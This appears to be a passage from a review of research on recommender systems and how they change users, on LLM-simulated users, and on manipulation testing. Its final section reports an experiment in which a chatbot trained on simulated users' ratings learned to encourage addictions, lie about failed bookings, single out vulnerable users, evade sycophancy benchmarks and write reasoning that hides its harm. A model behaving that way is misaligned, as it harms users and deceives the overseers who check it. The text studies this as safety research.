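In the Spotify experiment, personalized recommendations made listeners differ more from one another than popularity rankings did. This is compatible with the simulation by Chaney and colleagues, in which recommenders made users too similar, because popularity rankings made users most alike there too. The experiment did not test the effect of repeated retraining, because Spotify did not update either set of recommendations during the experiment.

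Other platforms have produced different results. Holtz and colleagues cite a field experiment by Claussen and colleagues in which personalization narrowed individual consumption. In another, by Lee and Hosanagar, a recommender left individual variety unchanged or slightly higher but reduced diversity across users.

The Spotify experiment also comes closer than the others to measuring tastes. The recommendations changed what people streamed even from parts of the app that the experiment had not altered. In a later version of the paper, Holtz and colleagues report that the effects faded quickly once the experiment ended, and that people on average returned to the listening habits they would have had without it. Two weeks of recommendations therefore affected what people played without leaving them with new tastes. A simulated user following the growing-interest rule would have kept the new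 tastes.

### What YouTube recommends to bots

Researchers have studied political polarization more than variety. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) tested whether YouTube leads viewers toward extreme content by running automated accounts that copied real people. The researchers took 125 viewing histories from a panel that recorded Americans' desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022, and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right channels.

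For each real person's history, four bots first watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube would have the same data on all four. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three followed recommendations, with one picking the top sidebar video, one a random sidebar video and one a random homepage video. If recommendations draw people toward extreme content, these three should have watched more partisan videos than the bot that copied the person.

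On average, they ended up with less. The difference was small for centrist viewers but grew with the amount of far-right content in the first 60 videos. Each additional far-right video widened the gap by 0.002 to 0.003 on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08, so twenty more would widen it by about half to three quarters of a standard deviation.

In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 to 40 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history was. The homepage adapted more slowly and still recommended a few far-right videos after 90. This is evidence against a strong form of lock-in, in which the recommender keeps recommending videos that match an interest the viewer has dropped.

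Bots have no preferences to shift, so this method can measure only what YouTube recommends. It also assumes that the real person's viewing reflects their own preferences. If months of recommendations had made someone partisan before the panel recorded their history, the method would still count their partisan viewing as their own preference. Even moderate recommendations don't rule out manipulation. The feed in the user-tampering simulation polarized simulated users by showing them articles from the opposing side, which a bot audit would probably have scored as moderating. The audit provides no evidence that YouTube uses this strategy.

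Hosseinmardi and colleagues also limit their conclusions to YouTube after 2019, when it changed its algorithm to reduce what it called borderline content. They compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and they can't rule out that YouTube would have responded differently at normal speed.

### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

An experiment with human viewers can measure how recommendations affect opinions, which studies using bots leave out. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that looked like YouTube and used its real videos and recommendations. Participants started with a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. The researchers randomly gave them either a balanced recommender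 or a slanted one, which mostly offered videos from the same side as the last one watched. They surveyed participants' opinions a week before the viewing session and immediately after it.

*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023) covers three experiments with 7,851 people. The slanted recommender changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had little effect on their policy opinions. The later published version covers four experiments with just under 9,000 people and reports no detectable short-term polarization.

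The slant was stronger than YouTube's own, so the absence of an effect is more informative. In the earlier example of biased assimilation, five videos raised Ana's liking for woodworking from 0.60 to 0.88. If political opinions responded nearly that quickly, an experiment of this size should have detected it. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues say their design does not address long-term exposure or people who may be particularly susceptible.

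### Switching a feed off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Engagement fell and these users saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no change in polarization or political attitudes. Many readers took this as evidence that feed algorithms have little political effect.

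In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feed's effects depend on which feed people used before. In the summer of 2023, they recruited active US users of X, some of whom already used the chronological feed, and randomly assigned them to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

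Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in the Meta study, but switching it on did. Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithmic one gave more conservative answers on an index of policy and current-affairs questions. The difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were also 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republicans' policy priorities. Neither switch affected party identification or affective polarization (the difference between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other one).

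The proposed explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, which they then kept following. If people who had moved to the algorithmic feed had returned to the chronological one, they would have seen 60% more posts from conservative accounts than people who had never left it. People who already use the algorithmic feed have built up similar lists of followed accounts, so turning the algorithm off removes only part of its influence.

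This matters for simulations because a feed's effect can last without changing the user's preferences. A simulated user with fixed tastes and a list of followed accounts could reproduce some of that lasting effect. Because effects can last, a null result from switching a feed off could mean either that the algorithm is harmless or that it changed people earlier.

The asymmetry could have other explanations. Users had chosen their original settings, and people who choose chronological feeds may react differently to new content. They were also the smaller group, with 1,206 people in the final sample. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, but Gauthier and colleagues had too few participants to test this reliably. Their results also depend on which posts X was promoting in 2023. The algorithm favored conservative content, so the overall shift to the right is evidence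 of persuasion. The polarization simulations would predict that each side becomes more extreme, which this shift does not show.

A more targeted experiment did change how people felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and software moved them up or down in participants' feeds. Seeing more or fewer of these posts changed feelings toward the other party by two points on a 100-point scale, with similar effects for both parties. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect would grow, level off or fade with continued exposure.

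These feed experiments either compare the platform's existing algorithm with a chronological feed or rearrange the algorithm's output, so they don't test what happens when a company trains its algorithm over a longer horizon.

### Measuring changes that take months

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes a method that Google's search-advertising team has for measuring slow changes in behavior. People learn to ignore ads after seeing poor ones and pay more attention after seeing good ones. This learning is hard to separate from the immediate effect of showing different ads.

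To isolate the effect of users' earlier experience, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, follow the treatment with a period in which both groups get the same thing. Suppose one group sees extra ads for three months while another sees the usual number, and then both see the usual number. If the first group still clicks on fewer ads, the cause must be its earlier experience, because both groups now see the same kind of page.

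To avoid waiting three months for any result, the team added another comparison. Each day they drew a new sample of people who had been seeing the usual ads and showed them the extra ads for that day only. They compared this sample with people who had been seeing the extra ads for weeks, which let them measure users' learning as it happened. Across ten changes to Google's ad system, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and ad quality predicted whether it rose or fell.

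The studies led Google to reduce the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana et al., 2019) reports experiments on how members' behavior changes over time with different ads. This research supports the chocolate-and-kale simulation's assumption that content with an immediate reward can reduce engagement later. However, it measures habits of attention, and a person can stop noticing ads without wanting different products.

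YouTube has found slow effects from variety. Wilhelm, Ramanathan and Gillenwater (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, tested a model that favors slates of good videos that differ from one another. In a simple version with two videos, a slate's score is

q₁² q₂² (1 − s²)

where q₁ and q₂ are the videos' predicted qualities and s is their similarity, from 0 to 1. Two nearly identical woodworking videos with a similarity of 0.9 keep only 19% of the score that their quality would earn them. A woodworking video and an astronomy video with a similarity of 0.2 keep 96%, so they score five times as high if the qualities are equal.

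This model substantially increased both short-term and long-term engagement on YouTube's live homepage. *Graph Exploration Matters* (2023) reports a similar pattern after WeChat diversified its video feed, with gains in time spent and in users' weekly return rate that grew over time. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (2024) describes a later system that varied recommendations according to what users might want to do. In live experiments, it increased the number of daily users and their enjoyment.

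These results are evidence against assuming that feeds generally maximize long-term engagement by narrowing people's interests, as the feed did in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues. They fit the satiation rule better. But people may also return more often because a varied feed is more likely to contain something they already like, which would not require any change in their tastes.

### When the recommender changes instead of the user

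A field experiment in China shows how easily researchers could mistake a change in the recommender for a change in its users. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied 200,000 users of a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night viewing. In spring 2022, celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For half of the users, the platform raised these videos' ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the videos.

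In the group with the boost, late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use rose by 2.18%. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher. These effects are surprisingly large, given that only 18% of this group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group, and a typical user gets about 400 videos a day.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity content. The reminders gave it new evidence, and it changed their feeds accordingly. To test this explanation, they split each category's share of viewing into two parts:

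share of videos played = share recommended × rate at which users play what the feed recommends

The second part is the ratio of the two shares. The categories that gained the most recommendations tended to be those that celebrity fans already watched. The playing rate rose in nearly every category, with no clear link to celebrity content, whereas a new taste for celebrities created by the reminders should have made users especially likely to play related videos. Live-stream viewing, which a different part of the app controls, did not change.

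This is reasonable evidence that the recommender learned something, although the mechanism is less certain. Recommendations of games rose by 3.9% in the following weeks, and those of celebrity entertainment by only 0.6%. The recommender may also have been responding to the increase in late-night viewing itself, if people watch different things at night. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule out a stronger general attachment to the platform.

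The experiment also complicates Google's method of giving both groups the same treatment afterwards. Users returned to the same recommendation policy can still get different recommendations if the policy has learned different things about them. To find out whether a feed had changed Ana's tastes, a researcher would need to offer both groups the same list of videos and compare their choices.

### Two readings of small effects

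The small and null effects could mean that simulations exaggerate how easily people change. The people in the YouTube-like experiments barely changed their opinions, and the Spotify listeners returned to their old habits. Many simulated users, including those with growing interest or biased assimilation, have no baseline to return to. Real people also talk to friends, read other sites and do other things that a feed doesn't control.

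The experiments may instead have been too short. Suppose tastes follow an exponential curve like the one Google found for ad clicks, and approach their final level at a rate that gives

share of the full effect after t days = 1 − exp(−t/60)

The 60-day time constant is invented, since nobody has measured one for tastes. With that value, a ten-day experiment would capture 15% of the full effect, the seven-week X study would capture 56%, and a three-month study would capture 78%. A 23-minute session would capture so little that even a large experiment would be unlikely to detect it.

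Several experiments also measured different outcomes from the ones the simulations predict. Ana might come to want angry political videos every evening without changing her opinion on gun control. That shift would show up in a simulation that models her clicks but not in a survey of her policy views. Someone could also change their mind about a policy and keep watching the same channels.

The plausibility of each explanation depends on how quickly a simulation assumes users change. Simulated users whose political opinions shift noticeably after five videos now look like unrealistic models of most people. Drift over a year remains plausible, and the X experiment makes it harder to dismiss lasting effects altogether.

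| Simulated prediction | Evidence from real users | Current support |
|---|---|---|
| Personalization narrows what one person consumes | Less varied listening on Spotify; Lee and Hosanagar found no narrowing | Some, depending on the system |
| Recommenders make users more alike | Holtz and colleagues found the reverse when comparing with popularity rankings; Lee and Hosanagar found less diversity overall | Mixed |
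| Slanted recommendations polarize opinions | No detectable effect after a short session in Liu and colleagues; small change in feelings toward the other party in the reranking experiment | Little for short exposure; untested over many months |
| A feed changes people in ways that outlast it | New follows on X, but a quick return to old habits on Spotify | Some for behavior; weak for tastes |
| Poor content slowly lowers engagement | Learned inattention to ads in Hohnhold and colleagues | Good for advertising |
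| A longer training horizon leads a recommender to change its users' preferences | No direct test | Untested |

Ie and colleagues' live test on YouTube compared a longer-horizon policy with a myopic one, but it measured engagement for three weeks. To test the last prediction, a platform would have to train two policies that differ only in their horizon and randomly assign users to them for months. It would then offer both groups the same fixed lists and ask which items they wanted and how much they enjoyed them. If the prediction is correct, the platform would be manipulating half of the participants during the test.

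## Using language models as simulated users

Researchers who don't want to run that test on real people can run it on LLMs that play users. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on recommenders that use LLM agents and finds that the share of papers in which the agents simulate users rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025. It also lists the calibration of simulated users among the field's unresolved problems.

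### From numbers to text

In the SlateQ environment, Ana's interests are represented as numbers, and a formula turns them into choices. An LLM user simulator replaces most of this with text. The researcher writes a prompt that contains a persona, a memory of the user's actions so far, the items on the current page and a list of permitted actions. The LLM replies with an action in a fixed format, and a program carries it out and updates the memory.

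Agent4Rec, the simulator that Zhang and colleagues used, is a typical example. Its personas combine tastes that an LLM extracts from real rating records with numerical traits. *A Survey on LLM-powered Agents for Recommender Systems* (2025) lists these traits as activity, conformity and diversity. Each simulated user has a factual memory of what they saw and did, and an emotional memory of how they felt about it. The LLM retrieves relevant memories before acting, writes new ones afterwards and reflects on them. A user can view and rate items, go to the next page or leave, and then answer interview questions about the experience.

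Suppose the feed shows Ana three feud clips. A SlateQ user could only pick one or none, while an LLM user could leave and tell the interviewer that she is tired of gossip and wanted the second part of a woodworking series. Open-ended replies matter even more when the system under test is a chatbot, because no choice model can list everything a person might say next. But the LLM also generates the stated reason, which may not be what produced the choice.

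The drawback is that Ana no longer has a stored number for her interest in woodworking. Her tastes depend on the persona, the memory and whatever the LLM learned in training. A researcher can still save the memory, run two feeds from the same starting point and offer both copies of Ana the same list afterwards. But the simulator has no setting like the η in biased assimilation, so the researcher can't directly adjust how fast her tastes change to match a measurement of real people.

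*RecUserSim* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) added an explicit rule for new tastes to a simulator for conversational recommenders. If a recommended item is outside a user's known preferences but an LLM judges that it suits her, the LLM adds it to them. Ana could discover astronomy this way, but how easily she does so depends on the LLM's judgment, not on a measured rate at which people develop new tastes.

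### ContextSim and its test on a real platform

Most LLM-based user simulators model browsing in isolation from the rest of the user's life. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (Bougie, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ContextSim, which first simulates each user's day. An LLM writes a schedule of activities and places, then decides in which half-hour slots the user would open the app, in what mood and with what budget. To choose a persona, an LLM proposes five that could explain a real person's history, and the simulator keeps the one that fits best. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, the small open model that plays the user, on LLM-written explanations of why real people made their recorded choices.

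They then removed these parts one at a time. When a person had rated half the films, the full system told the rated films from the unrated ones with 82.4% accuracy. Without the training on explanations, accuracy fell only to 81.2%, but the share of steps at which GPT-4o judged the simulated user's reasoning to fit the persona fell from 84.1% to 46.4%. Without the simulated days, accuracy was 79.8%, and the correlation between simulated and real users' activity by time of day fell from 0.94 to 0.31.

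The choice predictions look weaker in a harder test, where the person had rated only one film in ten. Accuracy fell to 71.2%, while a program that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. However, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 93%, so the published numbers are inconsistent.

The evidence from real platforms is more persuasive. Bougie and colleagues used their simulator, ContextSim, to simulate 55 past live experiments from a food recommendation service, giving each simulated user only information from before the experiment. Its estimates of how many pages people would visit had a higher rank correlation with the real results than those of earlier simulators. The researchers also used ContextSim to choose settings for a recommender and then deployed it. The average viewing ratio among real users was 0.589 with these settings, compared with 0.521 under the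 original ones. Settings chosen with a standard offline score reached 0.535, and those chosen with the earlier simulator SimUSER reached 0.561. However, the published table has no margins of error, and its measures of viewing, liking and satisfaction can't show whether the new settings changed what people wanted.

LLM users also have knowledge that nobody wrote into the simulation. When Bougie and colleagues renamed a Neutrogena product "Neutrovia" and left everything else unchanged, it received 332 likes after ten steps instead of 468. Brand loyalty is realistic, but the researchers did not choose its strength, and other associations could affect results without anyone noticing. The simulation is also expensive. At their estimate of $13 to $16 per 1,000 interactions, training a policy on a million interactions would cost at least $13,000.

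### Two comparisons with real customers

Tau-bench is a benchmark for customer-service agents that handle airline bookings and shop orders. An LLM plays the customer and follows written instructions to, for example, return an item or change a flight. In 2026, two teams replaced that LLM with people.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people to carry out 165 tasks with the same agent, and compared them with 31 LLM simulators. Their User-Sim Index (USI) runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

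USI = (D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + D₄ + 100(1 − ECE) + E) / 6

- D₁ to D₄ compare communication style, how much information customers give per turn, how they seek clarification, and how they react to errors.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the average gap between the agent's success rate with simulated customers and with people, across five levels of task difficulty.
- E compares their ratings of the agent in a survey after the conversation.

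Each D averages the scores for several features. If a feature has frequency M in the simulation and H among people, its score is

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3% of theirs, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

Comparing groups of people with one another gave an index of 92.7, which is a realistic ceiling. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Communication style accounts for about two fifths of the gap. The index compares averages, so a simulator could still score well if its simulated customers all behaved alike.

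The simulated customers were too cooperative: they supplied complete information early, changed approach politely and rarely accused the agent of anything. The agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, reaching up to 77.8%, compared with 63.6% for people. The simulated customers were also too positive in the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more humanlike than people did and was more willing to use it again, although it was slightly stricter about whether the task had succeeded.

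Zhou and colleagues tried a persona prompt that addressed the faults they had found. It brought some behaviors closer to people's but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks. Four models trained specifically for user simulation or humanlike behavior scored between 46.9 and 67.2. Models with greater general capability were not reliably better simulators either, so newer models may not close the gap by themselves.

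*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested the same agent while changing only the LLM that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Someone reading a leaderboard could mistake a gap of nearly 9 percentage points for an improvement in the agent.

Seshadri and colleagues then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded in 30.8% of attempts at the hardest tasks, where it had failed in all five simulated runs, and in 39.0% of attempts at moderately difficult tasks, where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs. Chance could explain part of these gaps between simulated and human results, because an agent that fails a task five times in a row may succeed on the sixth try. Chance is less likely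 to explain differences between groups of speakers, since every group was compared with the same simulated results.

The average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 18 to 34, the gap was largest for speakers of African American Vernacular English and for Indian participants, at 18.9 points each.

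The researchers also read a sample of failed conversations. They blamed the agent alone in 48.9% of those with simulated customers but only 24.5% of those with human customers, who were more often at fault. A developer who relied on simulated customers might therefore work on the agent's execution errors and neglect its trouble with unclear requests.

### Sounding, choosing and changing like a person

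A simulated user can resemble people in how it sounds, what it chooses or how it changes, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others. ContextSim predicted choices almost as accurately when its reasoning became much less coherent. In the shopping study by Zhao and colleagues, a simulator predicted shoppers' next actions well but greatly underestimated the effect of a new ranking.

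A manipulation test depends above all on whether simulated users change as people do. A news feed benefits from polarizing a user only if this raises the user's later click rate enough. If the LLM playing the user is more impressionable than real people, the feed can learn to polarize users even when this wouldn't raise real people's click rates enough to benefit it. If the LLM is too hard to influence, a system that would manipulate real people could pass the test.

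Simulated users need to be persuaded by the same kinds of appeals as real people, as well as by the same amount on average. If emotional appeals work on people but claims of expertise work on LLMs, a system trained on LLM-simulated users will learn to claim expertise.

Simulated users also need to be able to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that tau-bench customers cannot decline the goal in their instructions, so their willingness to pursue it is fixed in advance. On a real platform, people who feel pressured may quit, and a simulation without this option will make manipulation look more profitable than it is.

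### Whether LLM users change their minds as people do

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested LLMs on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers built 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply to the same post. Eight LLMs played the original poster and judged each reply separately.

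The models got 41% to 46% of the judgments wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 to 0.178. The models also erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about three quarters of the replies that had failed to persuade the poster, while GLM-4.7 rejected about three fifths of those that had succeeded.

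The low agreement is less informative than the kinds of argument that worked, because even another person might struggle to predict a stranger's response from a single post. Replies with new material were more likely to persuade people but less likely to persuade LLMs. Purely emotional appeals succeeded 41.7% of the time with people and 24.3% with LLMs, though these made up only 1% of replies. Signs of credibility influenced LLMs more than people. LLMs also agreed with one another considerably more than with people, so training a policy across several LLM users would not remove the errors they share.

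When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite predicted the poster's response as an outside observer instead of role-playing the poster, its false acceptances fell from 37.6% to 8.6% of all judgments. Chen and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to give way when they face an argument directly. But as observers, all eight models rejected too many of the arguments that had persuaded the posters.

In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to simulate participants in an experiment on social influence. In the experiment, people rated a political statement from 0 to 4, saw other participants' ratings and could then revise their own. Proma and colleagues gave 12 LLMs the demographic details and personality scores of 341 of these people, and showed them what each person had seen.

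The LLMs generally changed their ratings more than people did. To measure conformity, the researchers correlated each participant's change with the distance between the participant's first rating and the average of the others'. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. It was higher for 11 of the 12 LLMs, significantly so for eight, and reached 0.55 for one. The LLMs were also poor at predicting which individuals would change their minds.

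Most of the LLMs in this experiment were too conformist, while some of those in the Reddit study were too stubborn. No single correction would fix both, so a researcher has to measure how the chosen model behaves in its assigned role. More detailed personas might help. The Reddit study used none, and Proma and colleagues used only basic ones.

Neither study tests whether LLM-simulated users form habits as people do. The Reddit data cover one reply at a time, and Proma and colleagues' simulated participants had no memory of earlier rounds. Bougie and colleagues say that ContextSim may still need persistent preference change, among other things, especially if researchers use it to train policies that influence users over time. Researchers would have to follow real people and their simulated counterparts for weeks to find out whether an LLM playing Ana would develop a taste for feuds as quickly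 as a person would.

### Checks on LLM users

The simplest check is to hide a person's most recent behavior and see whether the simulated user predicts it. Bougie and colleagues split their data by date to do this. Researchers should also compare the result with that of a trivial rule, such as always answering "no". This comparison would have shown that the accuracy figure in the test with few rated films was weak.

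A simulated user can also do well if its prompt contains the answer. In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) criticize an earlier simulator whose prompt included the items the recommender was supposed to find, because the simulated user can leak them during the conversation. They instead gave simulated users conditions that several films might meet, such as a 2016 film with Nicole Kidman.

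Bernard and Balog tested nine film recommenders and ranked them by the number of accepted recommendations per turn. An LLM-simulated user put about two thirds of the pairs of systems in the same order as real users' satisfaction did. A more traditional simulator with an explicit agenda matched 57% of the pairs, and random ordering would match half. They conclude that the LLM user is a viable way to compare versions of one system. But in their published scores, it ordered only two of the four such pairs correctly, although it narrowly missed the other two.

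*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) checks diversity by grouping similar behaviors into clusters and comparing how real and simulated users are distributed among them. If every simulated customer were mildly impatient, this comparison could reveal the lack of variety even if their average impatience matched that of real customers.

Another check is to change the system and see whether simulated users react as people do. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* describes Google's ConvApparel dataset, which contains 4,146 shopping conversations with good and bad recommenders, along with the shoppers' own reports of satisfaction and frustration. Simulated shoppers did not fully match real ones, even when prompted to quit if they got too annoyed.

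A more demanding check is to calibrate simulated effects against treatment effects measured in live experiments, as Zhao and colleagues did for a single experiment. Bougie and colleagues' 55 experiments are a good start, but a rank correlation checks only the order of the results. It could be perfect even if every simulated effect were three times too large. A researcher could estimate that factor from half the experiments and test the correction on the rest. For a manipulation test, the live experiments would also have to measure what people wanted afterwards, which few do.

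Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems*, propose recording the persona, task, model settings, actions and stated reasons for every run. If a simulated user behaves oddly, a reviewer can then check whether the cause was an unclear persona, a vague task or random variation. Ma, Xu and colleagues use a single comparison between a person and an LLM to diagnose problems, and do not count it as statistical validation.

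Many of these checks rely on LLMs as judges. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), for example, used LLMs both to simulate users and to label reactions, so both steps could miss the same things. In *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026), people checked 500 samples for each measure, which is a sensible precaution. They agreed substantially with the LLM judge (kappa of at least 0.72).

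### Simulators that are useful though unfaithful

The same study of simulated callers scores realism separately from usefulness, which it defines as how well the callers expose weaknesses in a fixed customer-service agent. A caller can be useful without being typical. If the agent refunds a simulated caller who lies about an order, the company has found a weakness even if real callers rarely lie.

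An agent can also perform poorly because the simulated user is faulty. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes research in which assistants did substantially worse with simulators trained on real users' messages, and takes this as evidence that overly cooperative simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues tested UserLM-8B, a simulator trained this way, which scored only 62.0 on their index and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attribute the lower success rate with such simulators to their limited ability to follow complex instructions. Someone has to read the conversations to determine whether the simulator is playing a demanding customer or malfunctioning.

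Zhou and colleagues still recommend LLM users for fast, repeatable comparisons across many tasks. People can then complete a smaller set that covers each domain and includes easy and hard tasks. Researchers can report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

An overly agreeable LLM user can make a manipulation test more sensitive, because a system needs little skill to influence it. Researchers would then have to check which of the strategies the test reveals also work on people. Passing the test is weak evidence that a system is safe, since a strategy that depends on emotional appeals or months of habit might work on people but fail on the LLM.

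## Testing language models for manipulation with simulated users

A recommender can only choose what to show, while a chatbot can also lie, flatter and give advice. To find out whether a chatbot would learn to do these things for better ratings, Williams and Carroll started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training, and rewarded it for pleasing simulated users. They used four kinds of conversation:

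| Setting | What the user brings | Replies per conversation | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A harmful urge, such as gambling or drinking | 1 | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | A request for a ticket, table or room, which fails because of an error the user can't see | 2 | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky for the first time | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users go ahead |
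| Politics | A question that reveals the user's opinion | 1 | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

### How the simulated users gave feedback

Another LLM wrote roughly 130,000 opening situations. In most settings, a second copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct then played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the rating model gave to each. For example, a reply earned 7.3 if the model gave a 50% chance to a rating of 8, 30% to a 9 and 20% to a 3.

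In the two-reply settings, a transition model estimated how likely the user was to leave. In the advice setting, it also estimated how likely they were to take the risky action. Users who took it had a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. Williams and Carroll accept that this is unrealistic, as is a booking tool that always fails. They aimed to show that manipulation could emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is.

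In each round of training, the researchers took the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as examples to imitate and the worst-rated sixteenth as examples to avoid. They updated the model with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples and doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. A company that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings has this kind of data.

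The paper describes a conversation's score as the sum of its ratings in one place and as their average in another. The difference matters when users can leave, because only the sum rewards the model for keeping them talking. For example, two replies rated 6 score higher than a single reply rated 8 on the sum, but lower on the average. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to check which one the code uses.

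### How far ahead the objective looked

Training credited each reply with ratings given at most one reply later. In the therapy and politics settings, it credited each reply only with its own rating, so training was fully myopic. The model still learned harmful behavior within a few rounds because these users already wanted encouragement or agreement and rewarded it immediately.

The advice setting is the closest to the user-tampering experiment, since the model changes what the user does and then receives a better rating. Even there, the user's values stay the same. Williams and Carroll call their finding "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. Their experiment is therefore strong evidence that a model can learn to exploit users, but it provides little evidence about induced preference shift.

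In exploratory runs, they also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no significantly greater harm than with one or two steps. Training was unstable at that length, and they concluded that their method was too weak an optimizer. The result is therefore not evidence that longer horizons are safe.

### Targeting 2% of users

Not everyone in therapy would reward a chatbot for encouraging their addiction, so Williams and Carroll divided the therapy users into a vulnerable group that rated such encouragement highly and a group that preferred honest advice. The chatbot could read background notes, which described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on it and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

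Suppose each group gives a 9 to the kind of reply it prefers and a 3 to the other kind. A chatbot that is honest with everyone averages 8.88, one that encourages everyone averages 3.12, and one that tells the groups apart averages 9. A developer watching the average would hardly notice the 0.12-point difference between the first chatbot and the third, but training compares individual conversations, where the preferred reply scores six points higher.

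The model could learn to target vulnerable users without notes that mentioned gullibility. In one variant, the only difference in the notes was that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the vulnerable users even faster. In another, both groups began with identical messages, so the model had to learn who was vulnerable during the conversation, much as the news feed in the user-tampering simulation profiled its readers. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

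### What the standard evaluations missed

Williams and Carroll tested the trained models on two public benchmarks for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, and one for toxic language. One sycophancy benchmark adds the user's opinion to a quiz question and checks whether the answer changes. The other checks whether a model praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user claims to like it. Training often barely changed the scores, even when every user in training was vulnerable. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched those of the original model.

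The benchmarks missed the harmful behavior even though it sometimes spread beyond conversations like those used in training. A model trained in the advice setting, for example, also lied about bookings. Williams and Carroll recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of conversation used in training, which usually only the developer can do.

Two mitigations, adding ordinary safety training and using another LLM to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, helped in some settings, but neither was reliable. Safety training could improve benchmark scores while the harm continued, and filtering sometimes led the model to steer users more subtly instead of lying openly.

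When the researchers had a model reason in writing before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, which could easily mislead someone checking the reasoning for bad intentions. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after the same training, so the problem was not limited to one small model.

### Simulated audiences and customers

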